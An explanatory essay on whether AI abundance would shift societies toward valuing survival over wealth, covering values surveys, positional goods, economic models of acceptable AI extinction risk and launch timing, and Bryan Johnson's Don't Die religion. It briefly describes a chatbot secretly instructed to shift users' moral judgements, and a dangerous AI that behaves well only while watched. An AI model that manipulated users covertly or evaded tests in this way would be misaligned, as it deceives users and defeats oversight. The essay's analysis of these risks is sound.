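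One explanation is that the list of absolute needs got longer. Nobody in 1930 could want antibiotics or a hip replacement, and hardly anyone would now give them up for a shorter working week. Another is that people share the gains unequally, so many still can't afford to work less. A third is that some people like their jobs. Much greater plenty might still succeed where a sixfold increase failed. If the economy grew 50-fold, as in one of the calculations by Bostrom and colleagues, and everyone got a good share, few people would need to work to pay for medicine, though growth of any size would leave relative needs unchanged.

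### What security does to values

Keynes, virtuism and Don't Die all expect societies to stop putting wealth first. The best evidence on whether growing richer has this effect comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who based his theory on two hypotheses. According to the *scarcity hypothesis*, people prioritise what they urgently lack, so those who are hungry or unsafe put food and safety first. When they feel secure, they care more about belonging, esteem, self-expression and beauty. According to the *socialisation hypothesis*, people mostly form their values before adulthood and keep them. When a society becomes secure, its values therefore change slowly, as the young replace the old.

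Inglehart (2008), in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, tested this with surveys from Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Respondents who said goals such as keeping order and fighting rising prices mattered most were classed as *materialists*, and those who chose goals such as free speech and more say in government as *post-materialists*. In 1970, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over. Among those under 25, who had grown up in the prosperity after the Second World War, post-materialists were slightly more common.

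Inglehart followed each generation for 35 years and found that the young did not become more materialist as they aged. Bad economic times, especially high inflation, pushed every generation towards materialism, but the effect wore off when the economy recovered. In Western Europe, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by four to one in the early 1970s, but by 2006 post-materialists were slightly more numerous. In the United States, a three-to-one lead for materialists had become a two-to-one lead for post-materialists. In the same period, materialists led by 55 to 1 in Pakistan, and post-materialists led by 5 to 1 in Sweden.

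This seems to support Keynes, because people who take prosperity for granted talk less about the economy. But under the scarcity hypothesis, esteem is one of the goals that secure people should value more, so status could become more important even as wealth becomes less so. The surveys can't show whether this has happened, because none of the goals respondents can choose from is about rank.

The results fit Don't Die less well. Johnson predicts that people will rank survival higher and wealth lower. But Inglehart's materialist goals combine economic and physical security, and in these surveys people who feel threatened stress both more than people who feel safe do. So if AI makes life rich and safe, people may take survival for granted and have little interest in a movement devoted to it. If AI makes life dangerous, survival may well come first, but people will probably worry about money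 too.

Johnson could reply that wanting order in the streets is different from wanting to live to 200. People who never worry about food have more time to worry about ageing, and people in richer countries pay more to avoid a small risk of death. That is a fair point about what the surveys measure, but it means the surveys can't support his prediction either.

The political effects of insecurity are a further difficulty. Inglehart and Pippa Norris argue in *Trump and the Populist Authoritarian Parties* (2017) that people who feel insecure unite behind strong leaders, demand conformity and reject outsiders. They note that the Nazis won less than 3% of the German vote in 1928 and 44% in 1933, after the Depression began. By the 1933 election Hitler was already chancellor and his followers were terrorising opponents, but the party had won 33% the previous November. The anti-Muslim Danish People's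 Party rose from 7% in 2004 to 27% in 2014, a period that included the financial crisis. A society that put survival first out of fear might therefore be the kind that Thiel warns about.

Inglehart and Norris also show how a country can grow richer without its people feeling secure. In their account, high-income countries went on growing for 35 years while nearly all the gains went to those at the top, and less-educated people lost income and job security. They expect AI to make this worse unless governments act, because it favours a winner-takes-all economy. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company may therefore move towards self-expression in the same year that her brother loses his job and moves away from it.

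On the other hand, security seems to increase concern for some dangers that everyone shares. In four countries with environmentalist parties, pure post-materialists were five to twelve times as likely as pure materialists to support one. This suggests that people who stop worrying about their own survival may care more about the planet's future, although voting for a green party is not the same as caring about human extinction. If so, plenty might shift support from putting personal survival first to putting humanity's survival first.

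### How far to trust the surveys

Critics dispute the cause of the shift. Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, found that economic security during people's youth made no significant difference to their later values, while current economic conditions did. They attributed the gap between young and old to education, since younger people had spent longer at school. If Inglehart is right, an AI boom that made children feel secure would change their values for life. On Duch and Taylor's account, it would do so only if the children also got more education, and a society that no longer needed skilled workers might give them less.

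Even if Inglehart's theory is right, the change would be slow. If an age of plenty began in 2030, the first children born into it would reach voting age between 2045 and 2050. The shift can also stop. In the surveys up to 2006, the two youngest generations of Western Europeans were no more post-materialist than the generation before them, which Inglehart attributed to inequality, youth unemployment and cuts to the welfare state.

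Newer evidence comes from the World Values Survey, whose researchers ask similar questions in most of the world. Its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places each society on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. The latest complete round of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study covers more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions, according to the latter's *New dataset versions*. Almost all the interviews took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The World Values Survey began its eighth wave in January 2024 and planned to finish it in 2026, although *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, from the Swedish foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, gives the end of 2028. Researchers cannot use the full survey to see whether AI has begun to change people's values until that wave is complete.

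### Goods that plenty cannot multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch explained in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) why growth disappoints people. He distinguished material goods, which an economy can produce in ever larger amounts, from positional goods, which it can't. A factory can make a washing machine for everyone, but only a few houses can have the best view of a lake. If everybody's income doubles, the same number of families live by the lake and they pay about twice as much. Education works in a similar way when employers use it to rank applicants. If everyone gets a degree, nobody gains an advantage from it, and ambitious applicants need a second one.

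AI could weaken this argument for some goods. A convincing virtual lake might satisfy people who like the view, and if machines did all the jobs, degrees would no longer determine who gets the best ones. But abundance wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to live where others can't, because one person can rank first only if others rank lower.

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey on how much people care about rank. They asked 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices:

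| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Your income | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Other people's income | $25,000 | $200,000 |

Asked to choose between two worlds, about half of respondents chose the one where they would earn half as much but more than everyone else. But most preferred having four weeks of holiday when others had eight over having two when others had one. The blog post *Mea Culpa*, which collects results of this kind, reports that people cared most about their relative position in attractiveness and intelligence, and least about their relative position in vacation time.

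The respondents had nothing at stake in their answers, and staff and students at one Harvard school are an unrepresentative sample. Some may also have doubted the instructions, because in the real world a person who earns half as much as everyone else has trouble buying a house. They could have chosen the first world so that they could afford one, not so that they could feel superior. The University of Vermont, describing a later survey by Solnick, reports that Americans would like to be "just ahead of the Joneses", which suggests that many people want a modest lead and don't much want to be first.

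A second survey by Solnick and Hemenway, from 2005, bears more directly on plenty. Respondents with higher incomes were about as likely as the others to choose rank over absolute amounts. If getting richer cured people of caring about rank, the richer respondents should have cared less. (The comparison isn't perfect, because someone rich in today's America is also ahead of others, while in an age of plenty everyone would be rich.)

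The same survey found that health and safety were among the least positional goods. This helps Johnson's case, because people who care about living longer gain from an extra ten healthy years even if everyone else gets them too. A society that put staying alive above wealth could therefore satisfy far more of its members than one that put wealth first. But some people would still want to be the best-looking, the cleverest or the most admired. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that a society best reduces envy when its members can excel at many different things and don't agree on which matters most. Danaher's many games would help reduce envy in this way, while Virtuism would increase it by scoring everyone on a single scale.

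### Energy and values

The historian Ian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that a society's way of getting energy determines how large and complex it can become, and therefore which values help it to succeed. Foragers live in small groups and own little, and they mostly disapprove of large differences in wealth and power. Farming societies needed people to organise labour and protect stores of food, and their members usually accepted that lords should rule peasants and husbands should rule wives. Societies that burn fossil fuels do better with educated workers who can move freely between jobs, and their members came to favour democracy and equality between the sexes.

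In this account, greater plenty has sometimes gone with more respect for the rich and sometimes with less. Farmers had far more energy than foragers and approved of inequality much more. People in today's societies have many times the farmers' energy, but their approval of inequality falls somewhere between the two.

If machines did all the work, a society would no longer need to praise people for earning and saving, which fits Keynes's prediction. But it would no longer need educated workers either, and in Morris's account equality became useful largely because societies needed such workers. A small group that owned the machines could grow rich without anyone else's labour or consent. On Morris's theory, such a society might return to something like the farmers' values, and people might think it natural for the owners to rule.

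Several critics reply to Morris in the same book. The classicist Richard Seaford objects that farming societies varied too much to share one set of values. Ancient Athens, for example, lived mainly by farming but was a democracy, though it kept slaves and excluded women. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes the values people hold from those they ought to hold, and argues that people can't see their own values merely as tools that suit their age. A woman who believed she valued equality only because it suits an economy run on oil would have no reason to defend equality when the oil ran out.

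Morris's history could be accurate even if Korsgaard's objection is right. But Morris generalises from only three kinds of society, and a society with an economy run by AI would be a fourth. His theory makes it reasonable to expect large changes in values, but we can't use it to predict which ones.

### Reminders of death

According to *terror management theory*, a theory in social psychology, people who are aware of their own death cling more tightly to their culture's values because belonging to something lasting comforts them. If the theory is right, fear of AI would make people in a culture that admires wealth admire it more. Some people might instead put survival first because AI makes them think about dying.

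In the classic 1994 experiment, American students who had imagined their own death took a more pro-American view afterwards than students who had imagined watching television. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated it in *Many Labs 4* (2019) with 21 laboratories and 2,220 participants. Some laboratories followed instructions approved by experts on the theory, and others designed their own version. Neither version reproduced the result. *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, by Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, reports the final analysis. The two groups of students differed by 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17), an effect that would be too small to notice in everyday life even if it were real.

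Armand Chatard and colleagues, who included one of the theory's founders, objected that Klein's team had departed from its own plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 people in each group. When they dropped the smaller studies, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen and colleagues then tried 45 ways of choosing which participants and laboratories to include, and most of the results counted against the effect. The failure therefore probably didn't depend on one questionable decision about the data.

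The experiment failed even though people can be made to think about death. The *Registered Replication Report* on another study, with 3,447 people in 22 laboratories, found that the reminders do bring death to mind, especially straight afterwards. Those thoughts don't seem to change people's attitudes much. A large older literature supports an effect on attitudes, and *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviews at least 643 studies. But journals publish successful experiments more readily than failures.

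Imagining death for a few minutes in a laboratory is also a poor substitute for living with a real threat for years. The replication is a reason to doubt that warnings about extinction will quickly change what people value, in either direction, but it is weak evidence of how an actual disaster would affect those values.

### Chatbots and moral judgement

AI might also change people's values by talking to them. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, whose average age was 23. Each participant read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly, and rated how immoral each was on a scale from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same case again.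 In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the case under secret instructions to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the person had answered above 5 and for strictness if they had answered below 5. In the other four rounds, it chatted about harmless subjects, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the cases once more.

| Average rating of immorality | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
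|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot moved people about half a point towards leniency and more than a point towards strictness, and neither change had faded after two weeks. It had much less effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

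The result is weaker than it looks, because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one next time, even when nobody has argued with them. Teng and colleagues checked for this by separately examining control cases that started above or below 5. Those ratings had hardly moved straight after the conversation, so the immediate effect seems real. But the high control ratings also fell significantly over the next two weeks, so part of the apparently lasting leniency might have appeared without any persuasion.

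The control group talked about cats instead of the moral case, so the experiment also can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about the case for five more minutes. A better control would be a chatbot that discussed the case without taking a side.

Judging a manager's favouritism is also very different from deciding whether survival matters more than wealth, and people may hold their deepest values more firmly than a rating they gave in 13 seconds. Still, small changes could add up if a company secretly instructed a popular chatbot to praise long life, or luxury, to hundreds of millions of users. Those users might not notice, since the participants in Hong Kong found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that talked about pets.

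## How much wealth or risk survival is worth

Richer people can have good reason to give up more wealth for safety even if their ultimate values never change. Hall and Jones (2007) use this idea to explain American health spending in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*. The more people consume in a year, the less they gain from consuming more, so a third car adds little for someone who already has two. An extra year of life gives them more time to enjoy everything they have, and that year gets better as incomes rise. A growing economy can therefore rationally spend an ever larger share of its income on health. Hall and Jones project that the American share will reach 33% by mid-century. Other causes, such as insurance that hides prices from patients, may also push spending up, so the trend alone doesn't prove their explanation.

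In this approach, the value of a year of life is *u*(*c*)/*u*′(*c*), where *c* is a person's yearly consumption. The numerator, *u*(*c*), is how good a year is at that level of consumption, on a scale where death counts as zero. The denominator, *u*′(*c*), is how much better the year gets per extra unit of consumption. The ratio is the rate at which the person would trade consumption for a better chance of living through the year.

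Suppose a life is worth $10 million and the average person has 40 years left. Each year is then worth $250,000, or about six times a yearly consumption of $40,000. If today's consumption counts as 1, a life-year is therefore worth 6. Many formulas for *u* fit that value, and they give very different results for a person who becomes ten times richer:

| | *u* = 6 + ln *c* | *u* = 7 − 1/*c* |
|---|---|---|
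| *u* today (*c* = 1) | 6 | 6 |
| *u*′ today | 1 | 1 |
| Value of a life-year today | 6 | 6 |
| *u* when ten times richer (*c* = 10) | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| *u*′ when ten times richer | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Value of a life-year when ten times richer | 83 | 690 |

The value of a life-year rises from 6 to about 8 times yearly consumption under the first formula. Under the second, where the benefit of extra consumption shrinks much faster, it rises to 69 times, and the person would give up far more wealth for safety.

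### A gamble on AI

The same numbers show how much risk people should accept to become rich. Suppose an AI system will kill everyone with probability *p* and otherwise multiply everyone's consumption by ten. If people refuse to use it, consumption stays at 1. They should accept as long as (1 − *p*) × *u*(10) is greater than *u*(1), so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − *u*(1)/*u*(10). With the first formula this is 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%, and with the second it is 1 − 6/6.9, or about 13%.

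More wealth doesn't always justify more risk. In the second formula, *u* can never reach 7, so even infinite wealth would not justify a risk above one in seven. In the first formula, a thousandfold rise in consumption would justify a risk of more than one in two.

Longer lives make a much larger difference. If the AI also doubles everyone's remaining lifespan, the limits become 1 − 6/16.6, or about 64%, and 1 − 6/13.8, or about 57%. The two results are now close because most of the gain comes from extra years, and the formulas differ only in how they count extra consumption.

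These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows how people would value life at ten times today's consumption. The method also treats every extra year as equally valuable, so a doubled lifespan would be worth a 50% risk of death even without any new wealth. Bostrom says few people would take that risk.

In the invented case of the AI that cures disease, the 5% risk of releasing it today is below all four limits. But the limits only compare taking the gamble with never taking it. Releasing the AI today at a 5% risk could be better than never releasing it, yet worse than waiting five years to release it at a 2% risk.

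### Charles Jones's models

Charles Jones, who wrote the health paper with Robert Hall, applies the same reasoning to AI in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and society chooses how long to use it before stopping for good. People should stop when the gain from another year, 10% of consumption, no longer exceeds the expected loss, 1% of the value of life. That happens when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption.

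With the first formula, people reach the stopping point after 40 years. By then they are about 55 times richer, but they have run a 33% risk of extinction. With the second, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they should stop when a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption, and since it is already worth six times, they should never start.

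Jones also considers AI that lowers ordinary death rates, and finds that people should then accept much more risk. A person who gives up some chance of survival for a cure is trading years of life for years of life, so it hardly matters that extra wealth becomes less valuable as people get richer. Someone who cares only about staying alive may therefore accept a bigger gamble than someone who hopes to get rich.

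The case for gambling is weaker if people would get richer without AI. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) adds such growth to Jones's model. In the one-off gamble above, if consumption would double without AI, the limits on acceptable risk fall from 28% and 13% to about 19% and 6%.

Society can also lower the risk by spending money to make AI safer. Jones (2025) estimates how much would be justified in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP every year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing. According to the investment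 newsletter *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, spending 5.9% is justified in one case even though it removes only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5% is justified in another because people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The comparison makes large spending on AI safety look normal, but it also casts doubt on the larger figures. At $10 million a life, a 0.3% risk would have justified giving up more than 30% of a year's GDP. The country may have paid less because closures removed only part of the risk, or because most of those in danger were old. People may also be willing to pay less to avoid a shared danger than the official value of life implies.

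In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety, and that in some cases people would do better not to build transformative AI. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks. They think democratic governments should justify the spending that way rather than by appealing to the vast number of future people, because that appeal would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

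### Whether growth makes the world safer

Jones's simplest model assumes that humanity is safe once it stops using AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that if dangerous technologies already exist, standing still is dangerous too. They give two reasons why faster growth might lower the total risk. Humanity would spend less time at each dangerous stage, and it would sooner become rich enough to spend heavily on safety. The second reason is Hall and Jones's argument applied to the whole species. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the result an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which risk rises as a society develops and then falls as it gets richer. (The economist Simon Kuznets proposed a curve of this shape for inequality.)

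For example, suppose there is a 0.2% risk of extinction each year until people develop good defences against engineered viruses. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is about 10%, but if growth is twice as fast and it takes 25 years, the risk is about 5%. This is a good argument for growth in general, but it works less well for a technology that is dangerous mainly at launch, because hurrying may make the launch riskier. If the faster path raised the one-off risk from AI from 5% to 15%, the total risk would be 19%, compared with 14% on the slower path.

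The argument also assumes that rich societies will spend their wealth on safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier work, a commenter objects that even rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. Two rich rivals might race each other even if both want to slow down.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the patient will probably die within months. Waiting for a better surgeon could help, but the patient might die first. Bostrom thinks this comparison is fairer than Russian roulette, because a person can stay safe by refusing to play roulette, while people who refuse superintelligence will still die of old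 age or disease.

The comparison depends on counting only people now alive. Without some great medical advance, they will all die, but humanity need not die out, because children replace their parents. Bostrom states this restriction and leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

His basic timing model uses the same lifespans as his simplest model, 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. These correspond to yearly death rates of 2.5% and about 0.07%. In the timing model, a failed launch kills everyone, and safety research lowers the chance of failure by a fixed proportion each year.

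If *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the death rates before and after launch, and *r* is the rate of safety progress, people should launch once the risk falls to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*). When progress is 10% a year, this is about 19%. At that point, another year's research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and launching immediately would have given them about an 81% chance of a very long life. The delay would therefore do about as much harm as good.

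The table gives some of Bostrom's results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9 years | Wait 14 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

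Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research lowers it at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, people don't have to wait long.

Bostrom then changes the assumptions. With a 20% risk today and 10% yearly progress, the best wait is 8 months. If people care 3% less about each year than the one before, the best wait rises to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries of life count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it is best to launch immediately. If people also value extra years less when they already have many, the best wait is 1.1 years.

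In a more realistic version, safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can study it directly. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, such a system is ready today with a 20% risk, and research lowers the risk quickly for a few months and then more slowly. The best pause is then 1.3 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 10%. Bostrom's summary, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means that it can make sense to reach a finished system sooner and pause there, because safety research is so productive at that stage.

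He does not conclude that governments should adopt any particular policy, and he warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

### How the ranking changes the date

The basic model overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom uses an annual death rate of 2.5% because it produces the right life expectancy, but the actual rate is only about 0.8%. People have 40 years left on average because the death rate rises steeply with age. The model therefore has about three times as many people dying in the first years of a delay as actually would.

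Changing that one number has a large effect. Every row of the table below starts from a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress. The last row is for someone who puts humanity's survival first, and it assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, which a successful launch would remove.

| Danger while waiting | Yearly rate | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, at Bostrom's constant rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
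| Death, at the present world rate | 0.8% | 6% | 11 years |
| Extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

The wait in the second row is slightly too long, because the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged. Still, personal survival favours much less haste than in the first row. As in Binder's model, humanity's survival favours an even longer delay. Someone who follows maxipok would wait decades in this example, even though about 1.8 billion people would die of ordinary causes in the meantime.

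The gap would shrink if doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that it could then make sense to wait much longer. If people expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would harm them less than a ten-year wait does now. One forum commenter complains that Bostrom models this possibility without estimating how likely it is. The complaint is fair because anyone who puts their own survival first should want to know whether ordinary medical research offers a safer route.

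### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's restriction to people now alive is a form of the *person-affecting view*, according to which an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody. The view fits a common intuition that people should make one another happy but have no duty to create more happy people. On this view, nobody misses out by never being born, so extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations is not a further loss.

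Derek Parfit raised a difficulty for this view. Suppose a country adopts a policy of using up its resources, and this changes which couples meet and which children are born. Two centuries later, everyone is poor, but none of them would have existed under a more careful policy. The policy seems wrong even though it has made nobody worse off.

Another objection, from a forum commenter on Bostrom's paper, is that by the same reasoning earlier generations should have risked everything for a tiny chance of immortality. If any generation had lost that bet, nobody would be alive today. The commenter also imagines that everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily. Most politicians would surely call this a catastrophe, but on a strict person-affecting view it is bad only to the extent that it upsets people now alive.

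Another commenter replies that people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future, since birth rates are falling and politicians mostly debate the interests of the living. The commenter also cites a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues. People asked in the simplest way did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad, but many more did when asked to think about the long-term consequences. Bostrom answers the critics that governments do far more for present citizens than for all possible future people. This is true, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring about them.

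Even slight concern for future generations can change how long it is best to wait before launch. One commenter reran Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. When the risk of extinction started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. In this test, the case for speed holds only if the person-affecting view is almost the only thing that matters.

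People who give future generations their full weight favour delay much more strongly. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, a forum essay by a critic of delay, describes their reasoning that the years and medical advances living people would lose are negligible compared with the loss of everyone who might come later. The critic is right that the losses to living people are real, since delay could mean that someone with Alzheimer's disease dies a few years before a cure.

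### Who takes the risk and who gains

A heart patient decides for herself whether to have surgery, but a company that launches a superintelligence risks the lives of people who never agreed to it. Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom replies in the forum that one can analyse what a choice would do for people without deciding who should make it. That is a reasonable defence of the analysis, but a company still wouldn't be entitled to launch without asking people, even if the analysis correctly showed that most of them would benefit.

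The AI researcher Jan Kulveit adds that people want things the calculation leaves out, such as for the world not to end. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel out, because grandparents would want to wait for the sake of the young and young people would want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents. People's concern for descendants who don't yet exist isn't offset in this way.

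Average life expectancy can also rise when only some people benefit. One commenter asks what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires received the treatments. By the figures in Bostrom's simplest model, they would gain 1,360 years each, but the world average would rise by only about four hours, so the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about one in 80,000. If a tenth of humanity received the treatments, the limit would still be about 77%, even though the other nine-tenths would risk their lives for no extra years.

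Many people think that policy should give extra weight to the worst off, a view called *prioritarianism*. Bostrom argues that prioritarians should favour launching advanced AI earlier, because the poor and the sick have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. This argument holds only if they share in the gains.

A footnote in the paper suggests another way to test the simplest model, which is to treat "risk" as the expected fraction of people who die. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. A commenter argues that almost everyone would refuse to kill 97% of humanity to give the rest very long lives, and that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse, since it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are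 acceptable. He also thought that killing people in a lottery might be morally different from letting technology advance. It might be, but someone who launches a system they expect to kill everyone is hardly just letting technology advance.

Finally, death may not be the worst outcome. One reader fears that powerful people could use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure in the gamble for tenfold wealth meant a life as bad as today's is good, rather than death, the highest acceptable risks would fall from 28% and 13% to about 16% and 7%.

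### Unknown probabilities

All these models depend on an estimate of how dangerous AI is, and nobody has a reliable one. According to DT Next, Jones wrote that the question of how much to spend "at first struck me as too open-ended" for standard economics, and he had to rely on rough estimates of the risk. Better economics can't settle the matter while experts disagree widely about the risk. Suppose half of a group of experts put it at 1% and the other half at 40%. If they deserve equal trust, the average is about 20%, which is acceptable with the first formula for *u* and far too high with the second.

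Uncertainty about the risk is a reason to wait only if waiting will reduce that uncertainty. In another of Bostrom's models, people don't know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, but they can test the system as they make it safer. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%.

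Such tests would make people more confident without making them safer if a dangerous system behaved well only while people were watching. Bostrom also notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to delay a launch when the results are bad.

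## What a religious or political framing adds to the argument

Jones and Bostrom ask how much risk of death people should accept in return for wealth or longer lives. A religious believer might refuse any such exchange. Bryan Johnson offers Don't Die as an argument anyone can weigh and, since March 2025, also as a religion. People who joined the religion would probably defend survival more loyally than people who only accepted the argument, but they might also find it harder to compromise.

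### What makes a value sacred

In *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912), the sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that things become sacred only when a group sets them apart and forbids people to treat them in ordinary ways. He thought these shared rules bind the group together. A flag is a piece of cloth, but soldiers have died to keep one out of enemy hands. A *sacred value* is a value that its holders refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods.

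Countries also hold things sacred. Robert Bellah's *Civil Religion in America* (1967) describes national beliefs and ceremonies that belong to no church. Presidents mention God when they take office but usually leave out Christ, and on Memorial Day whole towns honour the war dead. Protestants, Catholics and Jews can all take part in this *civil religion* because it doesn't replace their own worship.

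In *Politics as Religion* (2006), the historian Emilio Gentile distinguishes civil religion from *political religion*, in which a movement claims the whole truth and tolerates no rivals. Memorial Day is part of American civil religion, and people are free to stay at home. Under Fascism, a political religion, Italians could go to prison for mocking Mussolini.

Bryan Johnson's Don't Die movement has most of the usual features of a religion. Its supreme value is existence, and it tells a story in which superintelligence threatens humanity and the movement rescues it. In *Bryan Johnson on new ideology*, a podcast excerpt published by CEOInterviews, Johnson announces "new ten commandments" and says that humanity's only enemy is entropy, the tendency of things to fall into disorder, not other people or countries. He is also testing rituals and membership groups, and he wants to guide public life.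 *Bryan Johnson's Rx for immortality* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes him as saying that the species is moving to "a different value system".

Johnson's movement so far looks more like a civil religion than a political religion, because he lets members keep their own faiths and hasn't asked a government to enforce his. That could change if a government adopted it. Officials who believed they were saving the species from death might treat anyone who opposed their plans as complicit in people's deaths.

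### Earlier attempts to abolish death

Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, thought defeating death was everyone's duty and called it the "common task". Nations would stop fighting and use their armies to control the weather and end famine, and scientists would learn to bring back everyone who had ever died. The resurrected would need somewhere to live, so people would also settle other planets. Fedorov was an Orthodox Christian and believed God wanted humans to carry out the resurrection themselves.

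Fedorov thought it would be immoral for only the living to become immortal, because they would be enjoying forever what their dead parents had given them. Johnson's movement includes no comparable duty to the dead. Fedorov's version is far more demanding, and it leaves nobody free to decline, because every living person has that duty.

The Biocosmists, a group of anarchist poets and agitators, took up parts of this programme after the Russian Revolution but left God out. In 1922 their leader, Alexander Svyatogor, declared that the basic human rights were to exist forever and to travel freely through space. They published journals in Moscow and Petrograd, but the movement faded by the mid-1920s. The secret police arrested Alexander Yaroslavsky, who led the Petrograd group, after he criticised the Soviet government while abroad. Guards shot him in the Solovki prison camp in 1930.

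Johnson told Weiss that earlier generations "had to make up stories" about escaping death, whereas now it is "technically, potentially possible". The Biocosmists also believed that science had just made it possible. Johnson has better reasons than they had, because medicine has improved enormously since then, but his confidence is not evidence that he is right.

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future. The papers he filed for it described the worship of a "Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He expected machines to take charge eventually and hoped the transition would be more peaceful if people treated them with respect. The church never held regular services. He closed it at the end of 2020, gave its roughly $175,000 to a civil rights fund, and announced in 2023 that he was reviving it.

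Levandowski and Johnson both expect AI to far surpass humans. Levandowski concluded that people should worship it, while Johnson thinks they should concentrate on staying alive, so the forecast alone isn't enough to decide which religion to follow.

### Why Johnson chose a religion

Johnson's reason for founding a religion is that religions outlast companies and countries. Christianity and Buddhism have outlasted every government that existed when they began. But people remember them because they survived, and thousands of other sects have disappeared. A fair comparison of religions with companies would count the failures of both. Some companies also do very well when only survivors are counted. The Japanese temple builder Kongō Gumi, for example, stayed independent for more than 1,400 years.

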